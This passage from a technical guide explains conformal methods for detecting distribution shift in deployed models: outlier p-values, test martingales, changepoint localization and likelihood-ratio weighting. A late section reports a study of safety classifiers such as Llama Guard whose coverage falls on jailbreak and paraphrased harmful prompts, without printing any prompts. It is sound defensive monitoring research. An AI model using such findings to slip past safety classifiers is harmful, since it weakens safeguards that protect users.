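This share does not rise if the inputs become more ordinary. If the hospital stops admitting its most complicated patients, the p-values rise and fewer fall below 0.05. Checking the whole distribution for departures from uniformity reveals such a change. Song and colleagues' simulated curve can be used for this, since a batch of normal inputs crosses it only 10 percent of the time, and the same method gives a lower curve.

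Fisher's method, a standard way to merge p-values, adds up −2 log p over the batch and compares the sum with a chi-square distribution. Bates and colleagues show that it fails here because it assumes the p-values are independent. If the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent has a true rate of 20.5 percent. For one calibration set in ten, the rate is above 70 percent. They derive a corrected version of the test. The uncorrected test is safe if it uses calibration-conditional p-values.

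Outliers are much easier to detect in groups than one at a time. In the mammography data, Bates and colleagues detected 60 percent of groups of ten in which half of the inputs were outliers. When they tested inputs individually, they detected only 18 percent of the outliers, even with a more lenient target. Conformal test martingales accumulate the same kind of evidence over a stream of inputs.

### Empty prediction sets as flags

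An empty prediction set can also flag an outlier, because no label fit the input well. For inputs from the same distribution as the calibration data, the coverage guarantee limits the average share of empty sets to α.

With the probability-threshold score, however, an outlier often gets a normal-looking set. The model's probabilities must sum to one, so a chest X-ray model can assign a high probability of tuberculosis to an unrelated photograph. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) uses this example. It adds a term based on the model's raw outputs to the score, which makes the sets larger for unfamiliar inputs.

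Whether an out-of-distribution input receives an empty set, one label or several depends partly on the target miss rate, α. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) describes a classifier for the spectra of supernovae and similar events, tested on kinds of event outside its known classes. At α = 0.20, 40 percent of the unfamiliar spectra received an empty set. At α = 0.10, 77.5 percent of them received a single label, which was necessarily wrong, while 89 percent of familiar spectra received a single label. At α = 0.05, sets averaged 1.82 labels for unfamiliar spectra and 1.37 for familiar ones. An operator who watched only for empty sets could have missed most of the unfamiliar spectra at the two lower values of α.

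Empty sets are a better sign of an unfamiliar input if the score measures how typical the input is of each class separately. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) estimates the density of inputs within each class and gives an empty set in most of the input space. An input that resembles several classes gets several labels, so the sets distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Han, Xu and Guan, in *Conformalized Semi-supervised Random Forest for Classification and Abnormality Detection*, also use the unlabelled new data and train decision trees to separate each known class from it. Their sets contain the true label of a known class at least 1 − 2α of the time, even if the class frequencies change and outliers arrive.

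Some empty sets are expected even without outliers. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) points out that if α is 0.20 and 20 percent of the sets are empty, the empty sets account for all the expected misses, so most of the other sets should contain the correct label. The signal is a higher share of empty sets than on data like the calibration set.

### The score decides which changes are visible

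A conformal test can turn many existing out-of-distribution scores into p-values. Magesh and colleagues compared three of these scores on image classifiers. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's internal representation lies from those of the known classes, the Gram score measures unusual correlations within the network's layers, and the energy score summarizes the network's raw outputs. The table shows the share of outliers each score detected at a 10 percent false alarm rate, for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

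| Score | House numbers | ImageNet | Scenes (LSUN) | Scenes (iSUN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 93% | 83% | 84% | 83% |
| Gram | 90% | 80% | 82% | 81% |
| Energy | 42% | 95% | 97% | 95% |
| All combined | 95% | 97% | 98% | 96% |

The energy score is among the best on three collections but misses more than half of the house numbers. An operator can't know in advance which kind of outlier will arrive, and adding the scores can make detection worse. For example, if an outlier raises one score by one unit and lowers another by one unit, their sum stays the same.

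Magesh and colleagues instead compute a conformal p-value for each of K scores and flag the input if, for any k, the k-th smallest p-value is at most

$$\frac{\alpha k}{K(1+\epsilon)\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{K}\right)}.$$

The sum in the denominator allows for any dependence between the scores, and ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. With five scores, α = 0.10 and ε = 1, an input is flagged if its smallest p-value is at most 0.0044, or its second smallest is at most 0.0088, and so on. If the calibration set is large enough, the false alarm rate with that set is at most α with high probability. Magesh and colleagues used 5,000 calibration images.

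Combining scores can't help if none of them responds to the change. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training hadn't required the network to separate cats from dogs, so its representations of the two overlapped. The Mahalanobis score ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also found that the features that best reveal one kind of outlier can worsen detection of other kinds. The high rates in the table come from tests on whole collections of different images, so they are weak evidence of how well the methods detect a new class that closely resembles a known one.

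### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

An operator usually wants to know whether a prediction is wrong, but the outlier test checks whether the input is out of distribution. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difference in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* with a network that classifies 93.7 percent of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When they brightened the images in steps, accuracy fell to 80.4 percent, then 55.2 and 37.9 percent.

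Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 original images and 1,000 from the first brightening step, and detects the brightening perfectly. It rejects all the brightened images, although the model classifies 804 of them correctly, and accepts all the original images, including 63 that the model misclassifies. At the strongest brightening, most of the images it rejected would be misclassified. How useful a flag is therefore depends on the model's accuracy on the changed images, which the outlier test does not measure. The exception is an input from a class outside the model's label set, because every single-label prediction for it is wrong.

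Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a model's top probability tends to be lower both for misclassified images and for out-of-distribution ones. This helps catch errors but makes it do worse on outlier benchmarks, where misclassified familiar images are supposed to pass as normal. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares the top probability with GradNorm, a score based on the network's gradients, by the share of outliers that pass when 95 percent of normal images do. The top probability was 27.5 percent worse than GradNorm when all familiar images counted as normal, and 16.6 percent better when only correctly classified ones did.

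A hospital with labelled calibration data can make the same choice by keeping only the records its model classified correctly. The p-value then measures how unusual a new record is among those the model gets right, and the false alarm guarantee covers only those records. The test can flag familiar records that the model misclassifies, at a rate that depends on the score, but it will miss errors on records that look just like correctly classified ones.

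## How does a conformal test martingale raise an alarm?

A conformal test martingale tracks the wealth of an imaginary bettor who bets on each new case that the conformal p-values are not uniform. It raises an alarm when the wealth has grown more than luck can plausibly explain. The operator can check the wealth after every case without raising the risk of a false alarm.

### P-values for a stream

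The outlier tests in the previous section compared every new record with the same calibration set, so their p-values depended on one another. A martingale needs independent p-values. It gets them by adding each case to the comparison group as it arrives. The p-value of the n-th case, with nonconformity score $S_n$, is

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : S_i > S_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i \le n : S_i = S_n\}}{n},$$

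where θ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. Suppose four of the first 99 sepsis patients have higher scores than the 100th, none has the same score, and θ is 0.5. The 100th patient ties only with itself, so the p-value is 4.5/100, or 0.045.

If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent as well as uniform. If we know the first 100 scores but not their order, learning which one came last tells us nothing about the order of the other 99, so the 100th p-value gives no information about the earlier ones. The operator usually feeds in the calibration cases first, which gives the first deployed case a comparison group.

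### Placing the bets

Before each case, the bettor chooses a betting function f, which is never negative and whose integral between 0 and 1 equals one. When the p-value arrives, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by f(p). If p is uniform, the average multiplier is one, so the game is fair. A simple family of betting functions is

$$f_e(p) = 1 + e\,(p - 0.5),$$

where e = −1 bets on small p-values, e = 1 bets on large ones, and e = 0 does not bet. With e = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies wealth by 1.45, a p-value of 0.50 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. A bettor who starts with a wealth of 1 and sees twelve p-values of 0.05 in a row has 86. The thirteenth brings the wealth to 125, past an alarm threshold of 100.

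Real p-values vary more. Suppose that after a shift every new score is above the old median, so the p-values are uniform between 0 and 0.5. Wealth then typically grows by a factor of 1.24 per case and passes 100 after about 21 cases.

A bettor who knows how the p-values will be distributed can place a better bet. Vovk (2019) explains in *Testing randomness* that wealth grows fastest when the betting function equals the density of the p-values. In this example that function is 2 below 0.5 and 0 above it, so wealth doubles with each case and passes 100 after seven. But a single p-value above 0.5 would wipe out the wealth for good. Practical betting functions therefore stay above zero, and the two linear ones never lose more than half of the wealth on a single case.

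### Why false alarms are rare

Suppose 1,000 hospitals with exchangeable data each start with a wealth of 1 and stop betting if they reach 100. The game is fair, so on average their total wealth stays at 1,000. Wealth can't be negative, so on average at most ten hospitals can ever reach 100. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, states this in general:

$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } c) \le \frac{1}{c}.$$

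An alarm at 100 therefore has a false alarm probability of at most 1 percent over the monitor's whole life.

An operator can also read the wealth as a measure of evidence against exchangeability. Vovk borrows a scale from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, on which values between 10 and about 32 are strong evidence and values above 100 are decisive. On a standard collection of 9,298 handwritten digits, a martingale's wealth ended at 4.7 × 10¹⁸ with the digits in their original order. After a random shuffle, which makes the order uninformative, it ended at 0.014.

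### Switching between bets

A bettor who always uses e = −1 loses money if the shift makes the scores smaller, because the p-values then move towards 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses a strategy called the Simple Jumper, which splits the wealth equally between three accounts that bet with e = −1, 0 and 1. Before each case, the bettor moves 1 percent of the money in each account into a pool and divides the pool equally between the three. The transfers don't change the total, and each bet is fair, so Ville's inequality still applies.

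The strategy bets on both small and large p-values, and can shift its bets if the p-values change direction. This makes the alarm slightly slower. If every p-value is 0.05, the total passes 100 after 16 cases instead of 13.

Linear bets can win only if the average p-value moves away from 0.5. Suppose a regression model's score is the signed residual, the true value minus the prediction, and a shift makes its errors larger in both directions. The p-values then cluster near 0 and 1, and their average stays at 0.5. A p-value of 0.05 followed by one of 0.95 multiplies wealth by 1.45 × 0.55, or 0.80, so wealth falls even though the model has become worse.

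Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, replaces the straight line with Legendre polynomials, a family of curves of increasing degree that each average to zero. The second-degree betting function is

$$f(p) = 1 + e\,(6p^2 - 6p + 1).$$

With e = 1, p-values of 0.05 and 0.95 both multiply wealth by 1.715, so nine such cases are enough to raise an alarm. Higher degrees respond to lopsided and more complex patterns. Combining several degrees in one bet requires an account for every combination of stakes, or 625 accounts for five stakes and four degrees. An approximation that adjusts each degree separately needs only 20 accounts and loses little detection power.

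### What a long quiet period costs

On exchangeable data, wealth typically shrinks, but its average stays at 1 because a few runs reach very high wealth by chance. When Vovk and colleagues ran the Simple Jumper on a million uniform p-values, the median final wealth was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. This is far below the smallest positive number a standard floating-point format can hold, so programs should store the logarithm of the wealth.

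At that rate, wealth after 10,000 quiet cases is about 10⁻¹⁷. If every p-value from then on were 0.05, it would take more than 120 cases to raise an alarm, compared with 16 at the start. After a million quiet cases, it would take almost 11,000.

Two older procedures from industrial quality control avoid this by measuring how much wealth has grown since some earlier time. With $W_n$ for the wealth after n cases, the CUSUM statistic takes the best starting time, and the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic adds up all of them:

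$$\gamma_n = \max_{i<n} \frac{W_n}{W_i}, \qquad \psi_n = \sum_{i<n} \frac{W_n}{W_i}.$$

At each case, CUSUM raises its last value to 1 if it is below 1, so that past losses can't accumulate, and then multiplies it by f(p). Shiryaev–Roberts adds 1 to its last value and then multiplies by f(p), as if a new bettor with a wealth of 1 joined the game at each case.

The false alarm guarantee follows from this second picture. After n cases, the bettors have brought in n in total, and since all bets are fair, their combined wealth is also n on average. An alarm at threshold c requires a combined wealth of at least c, so the average number of cases before a false alarm, called the average run length, is at least c. The CUSUM statistic is never larger than the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so its average run length is also at least c.

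In return, the operator gives up the lifetime guarantee and may have to expect a false alarm eventually. A hospital with 20 patients a day and a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of 10,000 would wait at least 500 days on average for a false alarm, but any single wait can be much shorter. In simulations with a threshold of one million, Vovk and colleagues found a mean wait of 1.1 million cases, but a quarter of the false alarms came within 320,000 cases.

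### From a test of randomness to a retraining rule

Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced conformal martingales in 2003 as a test of exchangeability, and Shen-Shyang Ho first applied them to detecting change in data streams in 2005. In 2012, Fedorova and colleagues proposed learning the betting function from past p-values, so that the martingale could grow under any departure from uniformity.

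Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017), in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection*, made the method faster to compute by scoring every new case against a fixed training set. They also stopped the logarithm of wealth from falling below zero, which is the same as the CUSUM update. They tested the method on normally distributed numbers whose mean changed from 0 to 1, 1.5 or 2 after 100 cases. The table gives the average detection delay in cases, with each threshold set so that 5 percent of runs raised an alarm before the change.

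| Detector | Mean moves to 1 | To 1.5 | To 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical CUSUM, both distributions known | 6.1 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Conformal, likelihood-ratio score | 14.0 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Conformal, nearest-neighbour score | 33.5 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| Classical CUSUM, means unknown | 61.6 | 19.5 | 10.1 |
| Conformal, nearest-neighbour score, poorer bet | 193.3 | 71.0 | 16.6 |

The first three conformal and classical results show that not knowing the distributions lengthens the delay moderately. The likelihood-ratio score had an advantage because its formula assumed that the mean would rise to about 1. The nearest-neighbour score, the average distance to the seven closest training cases, did not use this information. The last row uses the same score with a different betting function, which made the delay up to six times as long.

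Vovk and colleagues turned the method into a rule for retraining. To test it, they trained a model on white wines to predict a wine's quality from its chemistry. They ran a martingale on 1,000 more white wines, then switched to red ones. The table gives the median number of red wines before an alarm. The thresholds were 100 for plain wealth, 10,000 for CUSUM and one million for Shiryaev–Roberts.

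| Score | Plain wealth | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed residual, neural network | 55 | 55 | 51 |
| Signed residual, random forest | 70 | 68 | 64 |
| Absolute residual, neural network | 88 | 88 | 81 |
| Absolute residual, random forest | 222 | 221 | 203 |
| Distance to nearest training wine | 29 | 29 | 27 |

The three procedures raised an alarm about equally fast because the quiet period was short. The choice of score had a larger effect on speed. The absolute residual, which sets the width of a basic regression interval, discards the direction of the errors, and with a random forest it took three times as long as the signed residual to raise an alarm. The best score for constructing prediction intervals may therefore be a poor choice for monitoring them.

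In some runs, wealth eventually stopped growing because the red wines had joined the comparison group and so no longer looked strange. An operator should therefore act the first time wealth crosses the threshold, without waiting to see whether it stays high.

To decide when to retrain, the operator splits the training data into three parts, runs one martingale for each part and retrains when two of the three raise an alarm. The operator uses plain wealth with a threshold of 100 for the early period. For later periods, the operator adds either Shiryaev–Roberts, with a threshold equal to the model's intended lifespan, or CUSUM, with a threshold found by simulation. For a lifespan of a million cases, a CUSUM threshold of 400,000 keeps the false alarm probability of each martingale below 1 percent. The probability that two of the three raise a false alarm is then at most 1.5 percent for each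 procedure, and at most 3 percent for plain wealth and CUSUM together.

The p-values are uniform for any exchangeable data, so one set of simulated random numbers gives the right threshold for every model. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) proves this property for conformal CUSUM and lists the need for random tie-breaking as a possible drawback.

A CUSUM threshold of 400,000 is unnecessarily strict for the first 100,000 cases. Vovk and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4n at the n-th case for this period, which also keeps false alarms below 1 percent over a million cases. In the example with 10,000 quiet cases followed by p-values of 0.05, the Simple Jumper would reach this threshold in 30 to 40 cases, compared with more than 120 with plain wealth.

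### Faster detection after a late change

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that the existing procedures can be far slower than necessary. In one of their examples, the number of new cases plain wealth needs to raise an alarm is at least about 9 percent of the length of a long quiet period, or some 900 cases after 10,000 quiet ones. The delays of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts can grow with the square root of the average run length.

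The second result depends on the bets. One example uses a linear bet when the p-values cluster towards the middle, a pattern that a linear bet can't exploit. Another splits its money between two bets in separate accounts, and the account with the right bet loses nearly all of its money before the change. The Simple Jumper avoids this second problem because its transfers leave every account with at least a third of 1 percent of the total.

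Their remedy is to start a new bettor at every case, as Shiryaev–Roberts does, but with ever smaller stakes that add up to 1. The bettors' total wealth is then a fair game that starts at 1, so the lifetime guarantee holds again. The bettor who starts just after the change has a small stake but no past losses. With one of their stake formulas, the bettor who joins after 10,000 quiet cases has a stake of about one millionth. If every p-value is 0.05 and the bet is e = −1, this bettor needs about 50 cases to reach a wealth of 100. A bettor who joins after a million quiet cases needs about 64, compared with almost 11,000 for the Simple Jumper's plain wealth.

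In simulations with a lifetime false alarm probability of 5 percent, in which the mean of normally distributed data rose from 0 to 1.2, restarting cut the delay by a factor of about 350 for the latest changes. The full method also learns from recent p-values which ranks have become more common, and adjusts the scores accordingly. Its delay after a quiet period of T cases is approximately

$$\frac{\log T}{D},$$

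where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different the new distribution is from the old one. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no method with the same guarantee can do better than this when T is large. For the simulated change, D is 0.72, so the formula gives about 13 cases for T = 10,000. This is only the leading term, and the simulations used a simpler version with a fixed score, so the full method's delay in practice remains uncertain.

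They also prove that no method with a lifetime guarantee can reliably detect every change that comes after a small, fixed number of cases. If the patients change after the fifth one, the stream differs from an exchangeable stream of the new patients only in its first five cases. A detector that reliably raised an alarm would therefore also raise one on many streams that never changed. Waiting longer doesn't help, because data from more new patients add no information about the old ones. This is a strong reason to begin the stream with plenty of calibration cases.

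### Finding when the change happened

An alarm comes some time after the change, so an operator who wants to retrain the model still needs to know which cases belong to the new distribution. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to construct a range of plausible times for the change from the data collected up to the alarm.

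The method tests each candidate time t in two directions. If the change happened at t, all cases from t onwards come from the new distribution and are exchangeable, so a martingale that starts at t should stay low. If the change came later, those cases are a mix of old and new, and the martingale tends to grow. A second martingale runs backwards from the case before t and grows if the change came before t. The method discards any candidate for which either martingale grows too large, and the rest form the range.

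Suppose the alarm comes at patient 5,000 and the estimated range for the time of the change is patients 4,930 to 4,960. The hospital can treat the patients before 4,930 as unaffected and recalibrate the model on those after 4,960. If the alarm came after a real change, the range contains the true time with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the detector has a lifetime false alarm probability of 1 percent, the overall probability is at least 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94 percent. The method assumes only that the cases before the change are exchangeable with one another, and likewise those after it. The operator must also be able to rerun the detector on other data, because the thresholds depend on how long the detector usually runs without an alarm.

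### Labels, and changes that do no harm

A martingale whose scores depend on the true labels can't be updated until those labels arrive, so it has the same delays as a coverage check. A score that uses only the input, such as the distance to the nearest training wine, avoids this delay. The distance score also raised an alarm fastest in the wine experiment. But a score that uses only the input can't detect a new strain that leaves the patients' records unchanged.

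Input-based martingales also raise alarms about benign shifts, such as one towards younger patients whose risk the model predicts well. Label-based scores reduce this problem but don't remove it. If the model predicts risk more accurately for younger patients than for older ones, the shift lowers the scores, the p-values move towards 1, and the account with e = 1 grows. The resulting alarm is correct, since the data are no longer exchangeable, but the model's predictions have become more accurate on average. Prinster and colleagues address this with weighted martingales, which adjust the p-values for mild changes in the inputs.

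An operator who cares only about coverage can also choose a bet that depends only on whether each case is a miss. For a target miss rate of 10 percent, a case is a miss if the p-value of its true label is 0.10 or less. A betting function that equals 2 for misses and 8/9 otherwise integrates to one, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. Wealth then typically grows only if the miss rate is above about 14.5 percent. At a miss rate of 25 percent, wealth passes 100 after about 54 labelled cases. This bet would not react to p-values that move from 0.5 to 0.9, but it would be slower than the linear bets to detect a gradual decline that has not yet caused misses.

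Exchangeability can also fail when the process that produces the data has not changed. In forecasting, for example, neighbouring values resemble each other, and in a hospital, night patients may differ from day patients. Vovk and colleagues recommend adding new cases in randomly shuffled batches, so that a regular pattern within each day does not count as evidence against exchangeability.

### Large changes that leave the p-values uniform

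Exchangeable data give uniform p-values, but so can some non-exchangeable data. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs a very large change that no conformal test martingale using the chosen score can detect.

In the example, the input X and the label Y are each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Given an input x, the label is then normally distributed with mean x/2 and variance 0.75. The score uses this exact relation, so it depends only on the distance between y and x/2. A smaller distance means a better fit.

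Now the mean of (X, Y) moves from (0, 0) to (20, 10), while the variances and the correlation stay the same. For an input x, the average label becomes

$$10 + 0.5\,(x - 20) = \frac{x}{2},$$

exactly as before. The distances between y and x/2 have the same distribution as before, so the p-values stay uniform. In a simulation with 10,000 cases before the change and 10,000 after it, the two groups formed completely separate clusters, yet wealth kept falling. When the mean moved only to (2, 2), the average label for an input x became x/2 + 1. This changed the distances, and wealth ended above 10²⁵⁵.

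The martingale also fails to detect any other move along the line y = x/2, but Hallberg Szabadváry points out that the predictions remain valid for the same reason. A 90 percent interval is x/2 ± 1.42 both before and after the change, and it contains the true label equally often. The change is a pure covariate shift, and it is benign because the model has the true relation at every input. A model fitted to data near 0 would have to extrapolate to inputs near 20. If its predictions there were wrong, the scores would usually change and the martingale could detect the change.

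However, the defence applies only to average coverage. Suppose that after a shift the sets contain the true label for everyone in group A, which is 90 percent of patients, and for nobody in group B. If group B's p-values are uniform between 0 and 0.10 and group A's are uniform between 0.10 and 1, the pooled p-values are still uniform. No bet on the pooled p-values can reveal the problem, but a separate martingale for group B would quickly raise an alarm.

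A second score can also expose a hidden change. In the Gaussian example, Hallberg Szabadváry detected the move to (20, 10) by combining the original score with the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the old data. An operator can instead run a separate martingale for each score or group, with a Bonferroni correction. The correction delays the alarm only a little here, because wealth grows exponentially. With 20 martingales, each threshold rises from 100 to 2,000. If the p-values are 0.05 and e = −1, the alarm then comes after 21 cases instead of 13.

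## What do likelihood-ratio weights restore, and what do they reveal?

Likelihood-ratio weights restore the target coverage if only the mix of inputs has changed and the calibration set contains every kind of input that arrives in deployment. An operator can compute the weights without new labels and use them to see how closely the old calibration cases resemble the new inputs. The weights do not respond to concept shift.

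### Reusing the old calibration set

When a monitor raises an alarm, a hospital can collect new labels and recalibrate, but the labels may take weeks to arrive. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, found a way to reuse the old calibration set in the meantime. Their method, weighted conformal prediction, gives each calibration case the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

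where p(x) is how probable the input x was at calibration and q(x) is how probable it is in deployment. Suppose group B grows from 10 to 40 percent of patients and group A shrinks from 90 to 60 percent, while the patients within each group stay the same. Each patient in group B then has a weight of 0.40/0.10 = 4, and each patient in group A has a weight of 0.60/0.90, or 0.67.

The new patient also has a weight. The patient's score depends on the unknown true label, so the method treats it as infinitely large. With n calibration cases, the shares of the total weight are

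$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

The threshold is the smallest calibration score for which the shares of all scores up to and including it sum to at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the usual rank rule.

Suppose the calibration set has 90 patients from group A and 10 from group B, every score in group B is higher than every score in group A, and the population then shifts to 60 percent group A and 40 percent group B. For a coverage target of 90 percent, the unweighted threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is the lowest in group B. The sets then miss the true label for about 10 in 11 new patients from group B, and overall coverage is about 64 percent. Likelihood-ratio weights give each group B patient a weight of 4 and the group A scores a total weight of 60. For a new patient from group B, the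 total weight is 60 + 40 + 4 = 104, and the scores up to the threshold must account for at least 90 percent of that, or 93.6. The threshold is therefore the ninth smallest score in group B. Coverage in group B rises to about 9/11, or 82 percent, and overall coverage to about 93 percent.

The proof adapts the rank argument. Suppose we have 101 records, 100 old and one new, and don't know which is new. If the data are exchangeable, each record has the same chance of being the new one. Under covariate shift, a record with a weight of 4 is six times as likely to be new as a record with a weight of 0.67. Each record's probability of being new is therefore its share of the total weight, so the new score is at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 0.90.

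### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee requires a pure covariate shift. The hospital must also know the weights up to a constant factor, which cancels in the shares. Every kind of input that occurs in deployment must also have been possible at calibration. If the hospital calibrated only on adults and then opens a children's ward, p(x) is zero for the children and no old score can represent theirs.

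Under these conditions, average coverage is at least 90 percent and can be well above that. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that unequal weights remove the usual upper limit on coverage, because a single case can hold a large share of the total weight. Coverage of 96 percent is therefore not evidence that the weights are wrong.

### Estimating the weights without labels

A hospital rarely knows p and q, but it can estimate their ratio with a classifier trained to distinguish old records from new ones. If the classifier gives a record a probability of 0.80 of being new, the odds are 0.80/0.20 = 4. With equal numbers of old and new records, these odds estimate the weight directly. With 1,000 old and 500 new records, the estimate is 4 × 1,000/500 = 8. Weighted conformal prediction gives the same result with or without this factor of 1,000/500, because it multiplies every weight equally and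 cancels.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested likelihood-ratio weights on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They drew some test points with unequal probabilities to simulate a covariate shift and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits of the data. With a target of 90 percent, unweighted intervals covered 90.2 percent of ordinary test points and 82.2 percent of shifted ones. The true weights raised coverage under shift to 90.8 percent, and weights estimated by logistic regression and by a random forest both raised it to 91.0 percent. The data had only five input features, which makes the ratio much easier to estimate than for images or text.

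The unweighted intervals were equally wide with and without the shift, as expected with a fixed threshold on the absolute residual. The intervals with true weights were wider than unweighted intervals from a calibration set with the same amount of information. Weighting can therefore make interval width a sign of covariate shift, even for a score whose intervals otherwise have constant width.

The random forest gave less stable weights. In about 2 percent of cases, it gave a record a probability of exactly 1 of being new, which implies an infinite weight. Tibshirani and colleagues therefore clipped its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, but some of the resulting intervals were still much wider than those from logistic regression.

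### Effective sample size and full sets

Unequal weights reduce the amount of information in the calibration set. A common measure of what is left is the effective sample size,

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of calibration cases. In the example with groups A and B, it is 50 out of 100. If 90 patients have a weight of 0.1 and ten have a weight of 5, the weights add up to 59 and their squares to 250.9, so the effective sample size is 59²/250.9, or about 14.

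This effective sample of 14 patients would give an unreliable threshold. If a new patient has a weight of 5, the scores up to the threshold must account for 57.6 of the 59 units of calibration weight. The threshold must therefore be at least as high as the highest score among the ten heavy patients, whatever the other 90 scores are. When Tibshirani and colleagues compared weighted intervals with unweighted ones from a random subset of the effective size, coverage varied from split to split by about the same amount. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this extra variability as a drawback of weighting. With 14 unweighted calibration cases, the standard deviation of long-run coverage is about six percentage points.

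A new patient with a weight of 10 has 10/69, or 14.5 percent, of the total weight. Since that is more than α = 0.10, the calibration scores account for less than 90 percent of the weight, and no finite threshold can reach the required 90 percent. The patient's set must therefore contain every label, or every possible value in regression. With this calibration set, the same happens to any new patient with a weight above 59/9, or about 6.6.

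Extreme weights mean that a few calibration cases represent a large share of the new ones. A low effective sample size means that coverage is right on average over many calibration sets but may be far off with the one in use. A full set, which contains every possible label, means that the calibration set has too few cases similar to that input. The share of full sets shows how often the hospital should expect a prediction that keeps coverage high but is of no use.

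The average weight is another check. True likelihood ratios average 1 over the calibration distribution, but the weights in the example average 0.59. An average this low suggests that the calibration set lacks some of the patients who now arrive most often, although the estimate is noisy with only ten heavily weighted patients. This check works only if the weights include the correct constant factor.

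Weights can also estimate how much coverage the old threshold has lost. The estimated coverage after the shift is the weighted share of calibration cases whose true label is within the old threshold. In the example with groups A and B, those cases are all 90 patients from group A and one from group B. Their weights total 60 + 4 out of 100, so the estimate is 64 percent, the same as the coverage calculated earlier. This estimate needs no new labels, but it relies on the same conditions as the coverage guarantee.

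### Weights that collapsed unnoticed

If a classifier perfectly separates old from new records on held-out data, the two groups hardly overlap. Weights can't correct for that, so the hospital needs new labels. But a flexible classifier can also perfectly separate the data it was trained on when nothing has changed, and the resulting weights are useless.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran into this problem with models that flag harmful prompts to AI systems. Leong first tested whether a monitor could detect a change in each model's scores by comparing the latest 100 or 200 scores with an earlier sample. The test streams began with harmless prompts and then switched to other prompts, most of them harmful. The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 streams. In 694, the alarm came after the switch and the monitor raised none in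 a matching stream without a switch. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

After an alarm, Leong's system estimated weights for 300 calibration prompts. It trained a logistic regression on the models' internal representations of the prompts (768 to 4,096 dimensions) and clipped the weights to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows coverage on two kinds of new prompt, with a target of 90 percent.

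| Safety classifier | Jailbreaks: unweighted → weighted | Effective size | Paraphrases: unweighted → weighted | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83% → 99% | 88 | 40% → 79% | 46 |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 300 | 37% → 37% | 300 |
| Llama Guard | 54% → 56% | 300 | 18% → 19% | 300 |
| ShieldGemma | 69% → 77% | 300 | 19% → 20% | 300 |

For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new prompts perfectly, and every calibration prompt got the minimum weight of 0.1. These equal weights carried no information, but they gave an effective sample size of 300 out of 300, so an operator who checked only that number would have concluded that the weights were fine. The small gains came at least partly from the implementation, which fixed the new prompt's weight at 1. This raised the total weight from 30 to 31, so the threshold had to cover 90 percent of 31,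 or 27.9, which is 93 percent of the calibration weight.

Leong then reduced the representations to 32 dimensions before estimating the weights, and tested this method on the jailbreak prompts, which the study calls temporal shift. Coverage rose from 55.5 to 88.5 percent for Llama Guard and from 69 to 89.5 percent for ShieldGemma. The effective sample sizes fell to 20 for Llama Guard and 85 for ShieldGemma because the weights now differed from one another. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128 dimensions both models' weights did.

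As a control, Leong randomly split harmless prompts from a single source into "old" and "new" groups and trained the same kind of regression for Text-Moderation. The regression classified 94 percent of its training prompts correctly but did barely better than chance on held-out prompts. To recognise this problem, an operator should check the classifier on held-out data and count how many weights are at a clipping limit.

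These coverage gains are weak evidence that weighting repairs a safety classifier. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so the shift was not a pure covariate shift. Even perfect weights would not have guaranteed 90 percent coverage. Leong did not measure set size, so part of the recovery may have come from sets that contain both "harmful" and "harmless", which do not classify the prompt.

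### Guarantees when the weights are estimates

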